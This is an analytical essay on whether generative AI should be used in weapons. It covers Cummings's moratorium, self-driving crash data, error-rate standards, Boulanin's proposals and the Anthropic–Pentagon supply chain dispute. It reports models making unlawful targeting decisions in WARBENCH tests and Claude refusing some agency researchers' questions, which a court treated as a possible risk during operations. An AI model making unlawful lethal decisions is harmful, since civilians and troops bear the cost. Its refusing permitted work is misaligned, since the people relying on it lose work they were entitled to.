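These numbers are too old to describe a planner in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% for lawful decisions in the *WARBENCH* tests. That still leaves 8 unlawful decisions in every 100, which supports her claim that these models make serious mistakes.

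### What self-driving cars can show

In February 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published a second paper by Cummings, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026). She calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, yet recommends "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans". The ban she rejects there would cover every kind of AI in weapons, so rejecting it is consistent with her earlier position. She objects that the same AI also runs in smart home devices and in route planners for airliners. The objection isn't strong, because governments can ban one use of a technology and allow the rest. They prohibit chlorine as a weapon, for example, and still disinfect water with it.

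Cummings's evidence comes from crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, compared with about 30% of crashes involving human drivers. Cummings thinks the self-driving cars were probably braking for obstacles that weren't there. Another 33% of the crashes followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% came from missed objects and 7% from bad plans.

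These are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash. For example, human drivers might have 100 crashes over some distance and be hit from behind in 30 of them, while self-driving cars have 40 crashes over the same distance and are hit from behind in 20. Being hit from behind would then account for a larger share of the self-driving cars' crashes (50% versus 30%), even though it happened to them less often.

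Self-driving cars are also only an analogy for generative AI. Cummings wrote in 2025 that they didn't contain it, "at least for now", and *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, includes a similar caveat about using such incidents to judge vision-language-action models. If false detections are a reason to keep a network out of weapons, they are just as much a reason to keep out an ordinary target recogniser, which Cummings's moratorium would still allow.

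Self-driving cars provide better evidence about how to test. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated missed objects and bad plans, but the two larger categories of failure emerged only on real roads. In one crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, failed to detect her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb. Simulation can miss a sequence like that if nobody thinks to include it, so Cummings wants governments to pay for physical test ranges.

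She also points out that self-driving companies depend on remote staff to help cars in trouble. Their safety record therefore reflects the work of both people and machines, but a weapon may move too fast for anyone to help it.

### Whether anyone has to predict each error

The moratorium would end when researchers can predict hallucinations, which could mean predicting each one or predicting how often they occur. Armies already use weapons that don't meet the first, stricter standard. A gunner can't predict which shell will fall short, but the army knows how widely the shells scatter, so it can keep its own troops far enough from the target.

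A limit on the error rate is therefore a fairer standard. For example, testers might have to show that a drone strikes the wrong vehicle at most once in 1,000 missions in open desert. Such a limit is still much harder to verify for a foundation model than for a shell. Shells obey the same physics in battle as on the test range, and an enemy can't redirect them with misleading inputs, as it could a model. A shell that misses also usually lands near its target, while a drone that picks the wrong truck could strike anywhere inside its boundary.

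Cummings stresses the randomness of neural networks, writing that they give different outputs every time, even for the same input. That is too strong, since some models can repeat their answers exactly. But repeatability wouldn't show testers how a model responds to a new scene.

Any moratorium has to allow trials with inert warheads, because otherwise nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift it. Cummings seems to intend this, since her other condition for ending the ban is that developers have access to real-world test facilities.

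### Whether the models are accurate enough to pick targets

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks arguments about human oversight and companies' "red lines" distract from the simpler problem that generative AI gets too much wrong. She says it fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She objects to using it in software that suggests targets to people as well as in weapons that choose their own, so having an operator approve each strike wouldn't satisfy her.

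The 50% figure is far too low for the best large models in *WARBENCH* and too high for the small ones, but it's close to what robot-arm models achieved when researchers changed the conditions. Small models and robot models are the kinds most likely to run on a drone.

Even a recogniser with a much better score can be wrong about half the targets it reports. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 vehicles using a road are military, and the recogniser labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will report 95 military vehicles as targets, along with 5% of the 1,900 civilian vehicles, which is another 95. Half of its reported targets are then civilian, although its accuracy is 95%. An operator who knows only the accuracy figure could easily trust the recogniser too much.

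### A pause that rivals might not keep

In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), Vincent Boulanin agrees with much of this but recommends something else. He thinks the risks currently outweigh the benefits, partly because there are no robust methods to evaluate how reliable these models are. He writes that a pause until such methods exist would be reasonable, but that the United States, China and Russia would probably reject it. Even if they agreed, they would doubt each other's promises.

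He therefore prefers to reduce the risk with measures that include rigorous testing, limits on the kinds of target a weapon can engage and on where and how long it operates, and a rule that the weapon can't change its mission parameters without human control. The limits on place and time are sound, because ordinary code can enforce them. But rigorous testing needs the evaluation methods that he says are missing. He also doesn't show that a country couldn't pause alone. The Pentagon could use its contracts to keep generative AI out of its own weapons without having to trust China.

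A country that paused alone might fall behind. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. They found that China was prototyping AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets. This is a good reason to take the competition seriously, though a request for a system doesn't show that the system works.

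Some supporters also argue that human control would be too slow. Cummings quotes two of them, Elbaum and Panter, who would let AI "function without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". But speed helps only if the weapon attacks the right targets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Cummings told the Associated Press that armed forces using these models would kill noncombatants and their own troops.

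The models might also help prevent wrongful attacks. Boulanin describes how a model that understands a whole scene could help a weapon recognise that soldiers are wounded or surrendering. It could also adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee, an ability Cummings says drones lack. If this worked, keeping generative AI out of weapons could lead to deaths too. But Boulanin presents these as possibilities and warns that the same model might miss a surrender if its training data lacked cultural sensitivity.

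### The companies' limits and Anthropic's dispute

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he described "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and asked who would oversee a large army of drones if no human soldiers were deciding whom to shoot. Better models could resolve his concern about reliability, but even perfect reliability wouldn't settle who should oversee the drones.

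OpenAI's conduct suggests that it sets a limit somewhere between handling orders and controlling guns. Cummings recounts that OpenAI cut off a user who had connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun. Shortly before, its partner Anduril had announced that the two companies would work on responding to aerial threats. In the Pentagon's swarm contest, OpenAI's technology would reportedly only translate commands. Cummings also cites OpenAI's admission that its latest models at the time had hallucination rates of 33% to 79%.

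Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that the company kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and those of its contractors.

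He designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that the law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and the court accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved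 those refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on it by early December. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

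The government mainly argues that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight, and that the department can't depend on a supplier whose restrictions could stop a lawful operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* calls such restrictions a "private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic also prohibits battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two the court described.

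Someone could accept the whole argument about authority and still want generative AI kept out of weapons. The department could demand the right to every lawful use and then decide to use the models only to translate orders, as some defence officials reportedly prefer.

Remarks by the judges who sided with the government also support Anthropic's caution. At the hearing, Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that might unexpectedly refuse an order might also strike the wrong truck. Testers can measure both kinds of failure, and *WARBENCH* counted refusals and unlawful decisions separately. A contract that permits all lawful uses wouldn't by itself make either less common.

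### What each limit would allow

These limits differ more than the arguments for them suggest. Some researchers would base a ban on human involvement instead of on the kind of software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one such proposal, by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, to ban the use of autonomous weapons independently of humans. The table shows what each position would mean for a language model that works with armed drones, taking the wording literally:

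| Position | Translates a person's order | Plans a strike that a person approves | Chooses and strikes a target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings's moratorium | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Officials who want translation only | Allowed | Not wanted | Not wanted |
| Anthropic's limit, as the court described it | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed | Barred |
| Ban on use independent of humans | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, even with hand-written rules |
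| The Pentagon's contract terms | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |

The moratorium is hardest to justify for translation. Cummings has a reason to include translation, since a mistranslated order can kill people, but testers can measure how often a model mistranslates. They have no comparable way to show that a model choosing targets on its own rarely makes errors, so the case for banning that use is much stronger.

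### The error rate, the comparison and the cost of waiting

People on both sides seldom say what error rate they would accept, so they can agree on test results and still disagree about what to do. Amodei's remarks on reliability, Cummings's condition and a contract for all lawful uses all lack such a number. If testers showed that a drone struck the wrong vehicle in 1% of missions, Anthropic and the Pentagon could each say the result supported its position.

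The acceptable rate also depends on what the drone would replace. Suppose artillery harms civilians in 5% of strikes, trained drone crews in 2%, and a new autonomous drone in 3% (the numbers are invented). The new drone would improve on the artillery but not on the crews. It might also be so cheap that an army would use it more often. Artillery used for 1,000 strikes a year would harm civilians in 50 of them, while the drone, despite its lower rate, would harm civilians in 150 strikes if it were used for 5,000. A fair comparison has to include how many strikes commanders would order with each weapon.

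Waiting also has risks. Soldiers under drone attack bear much of the risk if a defence arrives late, while civilians and friendly troops near a target bear much of it if militaries field a weapon before anyone knows its error rate. Boulanin points out that Ukraine relaxed its certification of new systems during the war, which is easier to defend for a country under invasion than for one buying weapons in peacetime.

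Where a weapon operates also matters. Cummings's moratorium treats a ship alone at sea that shoots down incoming drones the same as a drone that looks for trucks in a town, though it would make sense to demand far stronger evidence for the drone in the town. The ship has few civilians nearby to hit by mistake, and its crew may die if it waits. The drone in the town could kill many people by mistake, and its commander can often use another weapon or call off the strike.
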